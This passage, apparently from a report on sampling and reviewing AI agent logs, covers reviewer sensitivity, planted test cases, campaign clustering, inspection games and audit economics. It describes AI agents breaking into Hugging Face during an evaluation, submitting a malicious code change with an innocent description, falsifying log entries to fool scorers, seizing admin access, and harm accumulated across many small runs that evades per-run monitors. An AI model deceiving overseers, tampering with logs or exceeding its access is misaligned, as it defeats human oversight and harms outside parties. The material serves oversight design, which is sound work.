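In general, a careful review of a sample finds more high-risk runs than a hurried review of every run if f × s is greater than the hurried readers' sensitivity, where f is the share of runs sampled and s is the careful readers' sensitivity. When f is tiny, almost any full review finds more. For example, reading 500 of 100,000 logs with 80% sensitivity finds only 0.4% of the high-risk runs, so even a very poor automated monitor that reads every log will find more.

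Careful samples have a bigger advantage when the aim is to estimate how common a fault is. If 2% of runs contain a serious coding error and hurried readers recognise half of them, a full review of 100,000 runs will give a rate of 1%. That is half the true rate, though it looks exact because it has no sampling error. A careful review of 500 sampled runs that catches 90% of the errors would give about 1.8%, give or take 1.2 percentage points, a range that includes the true rate.

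### Rare targets and wandering attention

Most evidence on how people search for rare things comes from visual search experiments motivated by airport security and medical screening. These experiments show a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They note that changing the prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this research, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one, and they may also stop searching sooner.

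Training does not protect people from the effect. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Attention is part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) base that conclusion on tests of 60 people, with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials.

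Reviewers of AI runs look for something much rarer than breast cancer. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the incidence in Australia is about 115 per 100,000, more than ten times the prevalence of high-risk runs in the example. A reviewer who read ten random logs a day would open a high-risk one about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years, and would probably be less alert by the thousandth day than on the first.

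Still, the miss rates from these experiments may not apply to logs. Spotting a letter T among Ls takes a few seconds, while judging a log can take most of an hour and requires understanding what the agent did. Feedback may also matter. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues discuss, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which taught them that hazards were rare. Reviewers of logs seldom get this feedback, though they presumably notice that they almost never find anything.

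Giving people more time does not reliably prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove it, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that reviewers with 45 minutes per log will use the time well.

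### Correct flags that people dismiss

A reviewer may mistakenly clear a case that was correctly flagged. Anthropic trains its models on tasks called training environments and uses automated monitors to check them for flaws, such as ways to pass a task by cheating. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company believes such flaws cause a disproportionate share of its models' misaligned behaviour.

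A human reviewer had to judge every flagged environment, and by the spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Anthropic has not published how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

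When a person reviews only the runs that a monitor flags, the two sensitivities multiply. If the monitor flags 80% of high-risk runs and the reviewers recognise 70% of those they open, the scheme can find at most 56%. Where nearly all flags are false alarms, as in the running example, dismissing a flag is almost always right, and reviewers may come to do it by habit. A laboratory can check for this by having someone else reread a random sample of dismissed flags. Rereading 100 dismissals could reveal the habit if the fault is as common as Anthropic's flawed environments. High-risk runs are so much rarer that the same sample would nearly always contain none, even if the reviewers were careless.

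Reviewers can also understand a problem but underestimate its seriousness. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that its agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. A test that measured only whether reviewers noticed the problem would have counted this as a success.

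According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but a tired responder no longer has to prove that something is dangerous before acting.

### When the record itself is unreliable

Between late July and mid-August 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how they worked. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. Many were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2.5 million tokens, reading them all would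 take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

The AI agents that did most of the reading used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. They produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which were hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

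Because the analysts tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reading, their accounts could also be misleading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private code repository with an innocent-sounding description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first one might have exaggerated how concerning the behaviour was. A second reader with the same bias can therefore make a mistaken judgement look better supported.

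The analysts' independence was also a problem, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no case of an analyst lying but could not rule it out. It believed that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in six days without the analysts.

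Even a perfect reader would have had trouble with some transcripts. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because of technical resets, and an unknown share ended too early. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts, and the true share is probably higher because the software that searched for such entries missed several known cases. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not human readers. More skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

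OpenAI, however, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in METR's transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. METR gives more detail, counting 96 affected transcripts and describing an example. A laboratory would be unwise to assume that a log is accurate just because its own software produced it.

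False or missing log entries reduce the sensitivity of even careful reviewers. If reviewers recognise 80% of high-risk runs from complete logs, but only 90% of high-risk runs leave a log that shows the harmful action, the sensitivity to use in the formula is 72%. This figure is optimistic if agents are more likely to falsify the logs of the worst runs.

### Runs that are not on the list

A run has an inclusion probability of zero if it leaves no log or if its log never reaches the sampling frame. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 100,000 runs are missing from the frame. If reviewers read 500 of the other 99,000 logs and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 590 high-risk runs in the frame. All 1,000 missing runs could also be high-risk, so the upper bound for the whole week is about 1,590. If reviewers still find nothing, reading 5,000 logs lowers that bound to about 1,060,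 and reading all 99,000 without error lowers it only to 1,000. If nobody knows how many runs are missing, the sample gives no upper bound for the week.

Monitoring can have the same kind of gap. Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI states that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so their sensitivity was irrelevant. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

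OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to train its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For this kind of harm, extending a fairly good monitor to unmonitored runs is probably more useful than improving it on runs it already covers.

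The METR investigation also shows how the choice of sampling frame affects conclusions. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main communication channel. The investigators then substantially revised their report. Their scope still ended on 13 July, so their findings do not cover the final stage, which lasted until 19 July and in which agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

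### Planting known bad runs

A laboratory can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by adding logs of known bad runs to the review queue without telling them which ones. Airports test their screeners in a similar way with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a planted image, and must take extra training if their monthly score falls too low.

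If the laboratory in the example planted five logs a week, they would take up 1% of its review time. If reviewers recognised 40 of the 50 logs planted over ten weeks, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. A cautious laboratory would use 66% in the formula, which would raise the upper bound after 500 clean reviews from about 600 high-risk runs to about 900. The laboratory would also have to exclude the planted logs from its prevalence estimates and reveal each one before anyone shut down a research project because of it.

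Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 trials with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary trials, the students found more of the ordinary targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. But the additions raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to as much as 25%. Five planted logs among 500 would raise the share far less, so the laboratory should not count on this benefit.

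The planted targets also had to look like the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not search more thoroughly. Reviewers who regularly see planted data theft might get better at noticing data theft but not at noticing a quietly altered safety test.

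Making realistic bad runs is difficult. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* found few clear flaws in natural transcripts, so it created some by giving agents access to the correct answers. The agents often ignored the answers and did the task honestly, which left nothing in the transcript to detect. When agents were told to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners almost always flagged them, but such obvious cases are unrealistic. A laboratory that plants only blatant cases will overestimate its reviewers' sensitivity.

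Adding a log directly to the queue tests the reviewers but not the system that collects the logs. To test both, engineers can launch a harmless run that performs a recognisable forbidden-looking action in a sealed environment, then check that the run appears in the sampling frame and that its log shows the action. If 59 such runs all appear correctly, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it misses or misrecords fewer than 5% of runs like them. Similarly, OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test regularly whether its security controls work as intended.

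### Using a second reader

Two independent reviewers who each recognise 60% of high-risk runs will together recognise 84% of those they both read. Reading each log twice is still usually a poor use of their time in a random sample. If they both read the same 250 logs instead of splitting 500 between them, their expected number of finds falls by 30%, because the higher recognition rate does not make up for halving the sample. Second readings are more useful for a group of runs that the laboratory already reviews in full, because there are no unread logs in the group to review instead.

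The gain also depends on how much the two readers' mistakes differ. The July paper gave the same instructions to scanners based on two AI models and measured how many human-confirmed flaws each flagged.

| Type of flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| Answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
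| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% |

The second model helped most where both models were weak, and hardly at all where one was already good. These percentages are rough, since some are based on as few as ten confirmed flaws. Repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other more than the two models did, so a laboratory that wants a second automated review should probably use a different model instead of rerunning the same one.

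Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a second human reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A laboratory should therefore not expect planted logs to replace second readers if it has the resources for both.

Second readings can also measure sensitivity without planted cases, if the fault is common enough. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 500 logs for serious coding errors. One finds 30 faulty runs, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 24, a sensitivity of about 83%, and the second found 20 of the first's 30, or about 67%. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 20 = 36 faulty runs. Together the reviewers found 34, so they probably both missed about two.

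This method requires the reviewers to work independently. If they discuss the logs or read the same AI summary first, they will agree more often, and the method will overestimate their sensitivity. It will also do so if some faults are hard for everyone to see. In the July paper, the people who graded the final set of transcripts could see what the scanners had flagged, so their judgements were not an independent check.

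### Comparing logs with other records

Staff can find missing runs by checking the logs against an independent record, such as the job scheduler's list of computing jobs. Every job on that list should correspond to a logged run, so staff can match the two lists with software and investigate any entries that don't match. Comparing only the totals is a much weaker check. If the laboratory accepts a 1% difference between the computing time it paid for and the time recorded in its logs, 1,000 average-sized runs a week could be missing without anyone noticing.

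Staff can use network records to find actions missing from the logs, as well as missing runs. They could draw 100 outgoing connections at random and look for each one in the log of the run that made it. If all 100 appear, staff can be 95% confident that the logs contain at least 97% of outgoing connections. Any connection without a matching entry deserves investigation, even if the rest of the log looks harmless.

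METR used this method to judge how complete its transcripts were. The investigators had a separate copy of the messages the agents had sent each other, so they drew 100 at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about such figures. For instance, if 91 messages had matched, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 96%.

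Infrastructure records can also trigger alerts without staff having to choose the right transcript to review. The alerts that OpenAI describes from 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from tools that monitor its computers and services, and the last one led the company to discover the Hugging Face breach.

An independent record is useful only if agents cannot change it. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out. A laboratory can avoid this doubt by continuously copying its job lists and network records to a separate system that agents have no permission to write to.

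## Runs that fail together and agents that respond to checking

Careful reviewers with complete records can still draw the wrong conclusion if they treat related runs as independent evidence. A campaign is a set of runs that share an aim, a template or an agent. If an agent launches 200 runs from a template with a bug, probably all 200 have the bug, so a reviewer who has read one learns little from reading nine more.

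### How much evidence related runs provide

The intraclass correlation (r) measures how alike the runs in a campaign are. It is the share of all variation between runs that comes from differences between campaigns. An r of 0 means that two runs from the same campaign are no more alike than two from different campaigns, and an r of 1 means that either every run in a campaign has the fault or none does.

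The design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, converts this correlation into a loss of precision. If reviewers read m runs from each campaign they choose, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews they are worth. Suppose reviewers pick 50 campaigns at random and read ten runs from each, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 reviews count as about 91. If all of them are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/91, or about 3.3%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent reviews. In a week of 100,000 runs, that means up to 3,300 high-risk runs instead of up to 600.

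Estimates of common faults also become less precise. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. Here it grows by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated coding-error rate of 2% has a margin of 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.2. If results within each group were perfectly correlated, each group would act as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, and the 500 reviews would count as 50.

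Correlations well below 0.5 can still matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected an average of 20 answers per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that the design effect gives only a rough upper bound when a sample is clean. A beta-binomial model, which gives each campaign its own fault rate, is more principled. In the example, it lowers the bound from 3.3% to about 2.0%. But if about half the runs in each bad campaign are high-risk and the other campaigns have none, the bound is 3.0%. The approximation is therefore somewhat cautious, but all three bounds are several times higher than 0.6%. The IPPC's sampling standard also uses the beta-binomial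 distribution for pests that cluster within a shipment.

A laboratory will rarely find enough high-risk runs to measure their correlation. It could measure the correlation among coding errors and use that as a guide, but dangerous behaviour may cluster more or less than coding errors do.

The design effect does not apply to every sample of related runs. If reviewers draw 500 runs at random from the whole week, the detection formula holds even if the runs are related, because it depends only on how many of the week's runs are high-risk. The relationship matters when reviewers choose campaigns first, as above, or want to predict later results. Suppose all the week's runs came from 50 campaigns of 2,000 runs each. A clean random sample of 500 would still give an upper bound of 0.6% for that week. But next week's campaigns will be different, and the reviewers have seen only 50, so 3.3% is the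 safer figure for next week.

Reviewers who choose campaigns first should usually read few runs from each. If r is 0.5, two runs from one campaign count as 1.33 independent reviews, so the second adds only a third as much as the first. Reading the second is worthwhile only if it takes less than a third as long as the first, which is possible when most of the reviewer's time goes into understanding the campaign.

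Published results often leave out the information needed for these corrections. Kaur cites a safety test in which Anthropic put 328 questions to its model Claude 2 and sampled five replies to each. The company reported harmful behaviour on four questions. It did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per reply, which matters more to users.

### When a shared fault is easier to find

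Clustering helps reviewers if one run is enough to reveal a fault that affects the whole campaign, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations. Suppose the week's 100,000 runs belong to 500 campaigns of 200 runs each, and ten runs are high-risk. The table compares three ways to allocate 500 reviews.

| Where the ten high-risk runs are | 500 runs at random | Ten runs from each of 50 campaigns | One run from each of 500 campaigns |
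|---|---|---|---|
| In ten different campaigns | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| In one campaign, and only their own logs show a problem | 4.9% | 4.1% | 5% |
| In one campaign, and all 200 logs show the underlying fault | 63% | 10% | 100% |

The underlying fault might be a template that gives every run a permission it should not have, even though only ten runs use that permission. Reading one run per campaign is no worse than a simple random sample, even when the fault is not shared. Reading ten runs from each of 50 campaigns is the worst choice when the fault is shared, because the other 450 campaigns go unread.

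The comparison is less favourable when campaigns differ in size. If the audit selects one run per campaign, each run has a 10% chance of selection in a campaign of ten but only a 0.05% chance in a campaign of 2,000. The rule is therefore very good at exposing small, unusual campaigns but poor at finding a few bad runs in a huge one. A laboratory can compensate by drawing extra runs from the largest campaigns, and it must weight the results by inclusion probability before estimating totals.

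### Harm that exists only in a series

A campaign can be unacceptable even when every run in it is acceptable. Suppose each of 40 runs loosens a safety filter slightly. Each change is within the laboratory's rules and harmless by itself, but after all 40 the filter no longer stops dangerous requests. A random sample of 500 runs has an 18% chance of including any of the 40 and less than a 2% chance of including two or more. A reviewer who opened one would correctly judge it harmless. Reviewing more runs one at a time would not help, because the problem isn't visible in any single log.

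*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms of this kind, which depend on what is repeated, what is left out and how an earlier action changes a later decision. They may never produce a single event that reveals the whole process. Automated monitors have the same weakness as human readers. According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing safety monitors for agents typically judge each decision separately, so they struggle to detect a risk that builds up from steps that look harmless.

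For such harm, the campaign is the right unit to sample. For individual tasks in high-risk fields, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises judging whole episodes, such as a completed workflow, as well as recording which steps broke a rule, because an agent can look safe on average and still produce a rare catastrophic chain of actions. Kaur likewise counts a hundred attacks on a model by one expert tester as a single trial when the tester adapts each attack to the result of the last.

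To review a campaign, a reviewer looks at its aim, its changes in order, their combined effect and a few full logs. If this takes as long as reading ten logs, the laboratory's reviewers can cover 50 of the 500 campaigns each week, which gives them a 10% chance of selecting any particular harmful campaign. If all 50 are acceptable, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the 500 are harmful. This is weak protection, but reading 500 separate logs would provide none against this kind of harm.

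The reviewers also have to decide which runs belong together. If they group runs by template, they would miss a series in which several templates change the same filter, but they would catch it by grouping runs by the system they affect. A laboratory may therefore need to group runs in more than one way.

Where the harm is measurable, keeping a running total is a safeguard that takes less work. Software could compare the safety filter with last month's version and alert somebody if the total change was too large, even if each step was small. Similarly, IAEA nuclear inspectors check the gap between recorded and measured nuclear material in each accounting period and also add up the gaps over successive periods.

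### Inspecting someone who reacts

The calculations so far treat the number of high-risk runs as fixed, whatever the reviewers do. But a taxpayer or a government that expects an inspection may behave differently. Dresher (1962) analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In Dresher's analysis, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected country may also tamper with the collection the inspector samples from.

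Models of this kind are called inspection games. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents them as an extension of ordinary statistical testing that adds a player who chooses whether to break the rules. Random selection already gives the inspector some protection against this player, as long as nobody draws the sample until the runs have finished.

The simplest game shows how much inspection it takes to deter a violation. Suppose that obeying the rules pays nothing, an unseen violation brings a gain of g, and getting caught brings a loss of b. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected payoff from a violation is

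(1 − p) × g − p × b

This is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + b)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control. Inspectors must catch at least half of all violations to deter them if the loss equals the gain, but only 10% if the loss is nine times the gain. Reviewers who read 500 of 100,000 runs have a 0.5% chance of reading any given run, so they can deter a violation only if the loss is at least 199 times the gain. If they recognise only half of the violations they read, the loss must be at least 399 times the gain.

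Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained that inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine, so travelling without one no longer saves money on average once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check one passenger in 20. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly satisfied the formula. The income was probably poor partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors, so the checks were not purely random.

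False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish people who obey the rules. If an innocent party has probability α of a false alarm and loses f when one occurs, the required chance of detection rises to (g + αf)/(g + b). Suppose the loss b from a detected violation is nine times the gain g, a false alarm causes the same loss, and 5% of harmless runs trigger one. The threshold then rises from 10% to 14.5%. Checking each flag before imposing a penalty would bring it back down.

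### Why inspectors should commit to a rate

Inspectors have incentives too. If everybody obeys the rules, inspections look like a waste of money and the inspector is tempted to stop, which makes violations attractive again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act at random. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's equilibrium behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Heavier penalties for violations then reduce inspections but not the violation rate. This result assumes perfectly rational players, so it predicts real inspectors' behaviour poorly, but inspectors do face a temptation to relax.

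An inspector can escape the problem by binding itself to a rate of inspection, an approach known as inspector leadership. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, while the inspected party can count the visits. The violations might be, for example, thefts of nuclear material that together provide enough for a bomb. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

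With one inspection for four periods and a penalty equal to the reward, von Stengel's formula gives a 1 in 5 chance of inspecting in the first period. If the inspection is still unused, the chance rises to 1 in 4, then 1 in 3, and the inspector always uses it in the last period. The schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is convenient because an inspector usually doesn't know.

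The theory gives a laboratory a reason to fix a minimum review rate in advance and keep to it even after a long clean record. Factories, by contrast, use switching rules that reduce inspection after a run of accepted lots. Those rules make sense for a machine whose quality does not depend on being inspected, but they are riskier when good behaviour may be a response to the checks.

### How nuclear inspectors set their sample sizes

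The IAEA bases its sample size on D, the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to get enough material for a bomb. The method protects much better against many small thefts than against one large one, because a thief who opens many containers will probably open one that the inspectors check. Similarly, a sample of 500 runs will probably include at least one of 600 runs that together cause serious harm, but will almost certainly miss a single run that causes it alone.

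The advantage shrinks if each small theft is hard to recognise. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where nearly everything in an item is missing, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. It divides its sample between measurement methods of different precision to detect all three. Log reviewers have the same difficulty. If they recognise one of the 600 harmful runs only 5% of the time when they read it, their chance of detecting the scheme falls from 95% to about 14%.

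*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a thief takes whichever number of items is least likely to be detected, and reports the detection probability for that worst case. It also shows that a separate sampling plan for each group of items can overstate the protection, because a thief may take material from several groups. The worst-case detection probability across all groups can't be higher than the worst case within any one of them. In an illustrative plant with three groups and invented figures, the overall detection probability was 11.2%. A laboratory that samples each group of runs separately should likewise test its plan against a harmful campaign that spans several groups.

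Planning around an average run can also make the sample too small. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* covers the case where containers hold different amounts and a thief empties as few as possible. Likewise, if a harmful result would take 100 ordinary runs but only ten runs with wide permissions, the laboratory should set D at ten. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten in a random sample, it would need to review 25,900 runs instead of 2,950.

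### What random tax audits achieve

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to random checks comes from taxation. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied a random audit programme covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited people reported more tax for five years afterwards, and the effect lasted longer for stable sources of income. This change in reporting produced 60–65% of the total revenue from the audits, so counting only the money recovered directly would have missed most of the benefit. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour.

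An audit could also make people less honest, if they assume another is unlikely soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a shell never lands in the same place twice. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* used several years of random audits in Norway to test whether audits have this effect or deter people from breaking the rules again. Taxpayers found to have broken the rules complied better for the next six years, even though they had paid no penalty. Fear of punishment therefore explains only part of the improvement. Some taxpayers may have learned the rules, or realised that the authority could check that item.

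Results are more mixed for audits that target suspicious returns. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) examined about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those who had to pay extra tax after an audit reported 64% more taxable income the following year, but the study also found that audits could reduce reported income. The tax authority had not chosen these taxpayers at random, so the effect of the audit is harder to separate from other differences between them.

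These studies measure how people behave after being audited. The inspection game instead predicts that the possibility of an audit changes behaviour beforehand. The standard economic model of tax evasion makes the same prediction, but Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that it provides little guidance on what people do after an audit. A laboratory therefore has reason to be careful about using the tax results as evidence that a small chance of review will deter anyone.

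### Whether deterrence works on AI agents

A taxpayer keeps the same bank account and reputation from year to year, but an AI agent may never run again after its task and may not care what happens afterwards. If it has nothing to lose, b is zero and the deterrence threshold g/(g + b) is 100%, so no sample short of a complete review would deter it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that an agent pursuing a goal will respond to liability or punishment if it affects the agent's chances of reaching that goal and the agent learns about it while working. On this account, losing access to money or tools it needs for its task would be enough, even if the agent neither respects the law nor fears punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including lower rewards in training, restrictions on what an agent can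 do, and temporary exclusion, with heavier sanctions for repeated violations.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) is more sceptical. Classical deterrence requires the offender to anticipate a sanction, and the paper finds no sign of this in the incidents it examined. It also argues that an intervention can change the form or visibility of forbidden conduct without ending it. If training penalties are the only sanction, they may teach a model to evade detection unless developers monitor different signals from the ones they penalise.

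Part of the disagreement is about whether training counts as deterrence. Training can change a model's behaviour without the model anticipating anything. *RLVP* (2026) added a penalty for specific destructive actions and found that those actions were six times rarer than when training rewarded only the outcome. The agents also issued more productive commands, so they had not merely become passive.

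*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied an inspection game directly to training. One model wrote computer programs, a second decided whether to flag them as wrong, and both received rewards that depended on the result. In the paper's theory, the balancing audit rate is the extra reward for misbehaving divided by the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the penalty for getting caught. As in the human version, a heavier penalty reduces the auditor's incentive to look. The balance is also unstable, so the researchers adjusted the rewards during training. With a small model, this reduced false or unsupported answers on programming tests by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives.

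The deterrence formula is useful here even if the model doesn't care about penalties. If training rewards an undetected violation with g and penalises a detected one with b, the average reward for violating is again (1 − p) × g − p × b. When this average is positive, training tends to strengthen the violation. If developers checked only 0.5% of training runs, the penalty would have to be at least 199 times the reward to prevent this. Developers can use software to check far more than 0.5%, but the software's mistakes then affect what the model learns.

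None of these experiments tested whether a small chance of later human review makes a trained agent behave better. Until somebody tests this, a laboratory should leave deterrence out of its estimate of how many high-risk runs its agents launch. It has more reason to expect review to affect the researchers who set up the campaigns. They keep their jobs and reputations from one week to the next, and like the Norwegian taxpayers, they may correct their mistakes after a review even if nobody punishes them.

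## Combining full review of dangerous runs with sampling of the rest

If a small chance of review does not deter agents, reviews protect a laboratory only by finding problems in the runs people read. The laboratory therefore has to decide which runs to review in full, which to sample, and which to check before launch. A rule from manufacturing bases the choice between full review and no review on cost.

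### Deming's all-or-none rule

According to Baudin (2017), W. Edwards Deming considered acceptance sampling a waste of money and said it guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products. His alternative, checking everything or nothing, follows from comparing two costs.

Suppose it costs k1 to check one item, a bad item that gets through costs k2, and a share p of items is bad. If inspectors check a share f of the items, the average cost per item is

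f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2

The first term is the cost of checking, and the second is the loss from bad items that nobody checked. Rearranging gives

p × k2 + f × (k1 − p × k2)

If the bracket is negative, every extra check lowers the total cost, so inspectors should check everything. If it is positive, every check raises the cost, so they should check nothing. They should therefore check everything when

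p > k1/k2

Suppose a review costs a laboratory $50 and a missed high-risk run costs it $10 million. The threshold is then 5 high-risk runs per million, which at 100,000 runs a week is one every two weeks. The running example has ten high-risk runs a week, 20 times the threshold. Reading every log would cost $5 million a week and take 2,000 reviewers, but reading none would cost $100 million a week. By this rule, a laboratory with ten reviewers is spending far too little on review.

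For ordinary faults, such as a coding error that wastes $1,000 of work if undetected, reading every run saves money only if more than 5% of runs contain one. If only 2% do, the laboratory would lose $2 million a week by reading nothing and spend $5 million by reading everything, so it should read nothing.

### Where the rule breaks down

Deming's rule was meant for settings where a missed defect does less harm. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the rule's assumptions, including a final test that fails every product containing a defective part before it leaves the factory. If inspection misses a defective part, the product therefore only needs repair. A laboratory has no such final test, and a missed high-risk run may harm people outside it.

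The rule also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad item. If reviewers recognise only a share s of high-risk runs, the threshold rises to k1/(s × k2). When s is 50%, the threshold is 10 in a million instead of 5, which does not change the decision in the running example.

The loss is harder to price, and for catastrophic harm the rule's result depends mostly on the price chosen. If the worst outcome would cost $10 billion, the threshold falls to 5 in a billion, or one high-risk run every 38 years. Nobody knows the prevalence that precisely, and the people who would suffer the harm may not accept the laboratory's price for it.

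For sampling, the most important assumption is that the factory already knows p from a chart of past deliveries. A laboratory with a new agent doesn't, but it can estimate p cheaply from a sample. In the coding-error example, 500 reviews cost $25,000. If the reviewers find about ten errors, the rate is very probably below 5%, and the laboratory can avoid spending $5 million on reading everything. If a new version of the agent has raised the rate to 10%, the reviewers will find about 50 errors, and reading everything would save about $5 million a week. Catching the errors in the sample is worth only $10,000 to $50,000, but the sample is worth its cost because it can change the $5 million decision about whether to read everything.

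Sampling cannot answer the same question for high-risk runs. To show with 95% confidence that their prevalence is below 5 in a million, reviewers would need about 600,000 clean logs, which is six weeks of the laboratory's entire output. The laboratory therefore needs other evidence to decide where reviewers can read fewer logs, and the best evidence is usually what a run is able to do. Baudin describes a similar practice in factories, which accept deliveries from trusted suppliers without inspection and check every item from new or untrusted ones.

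### Reviewing before launch

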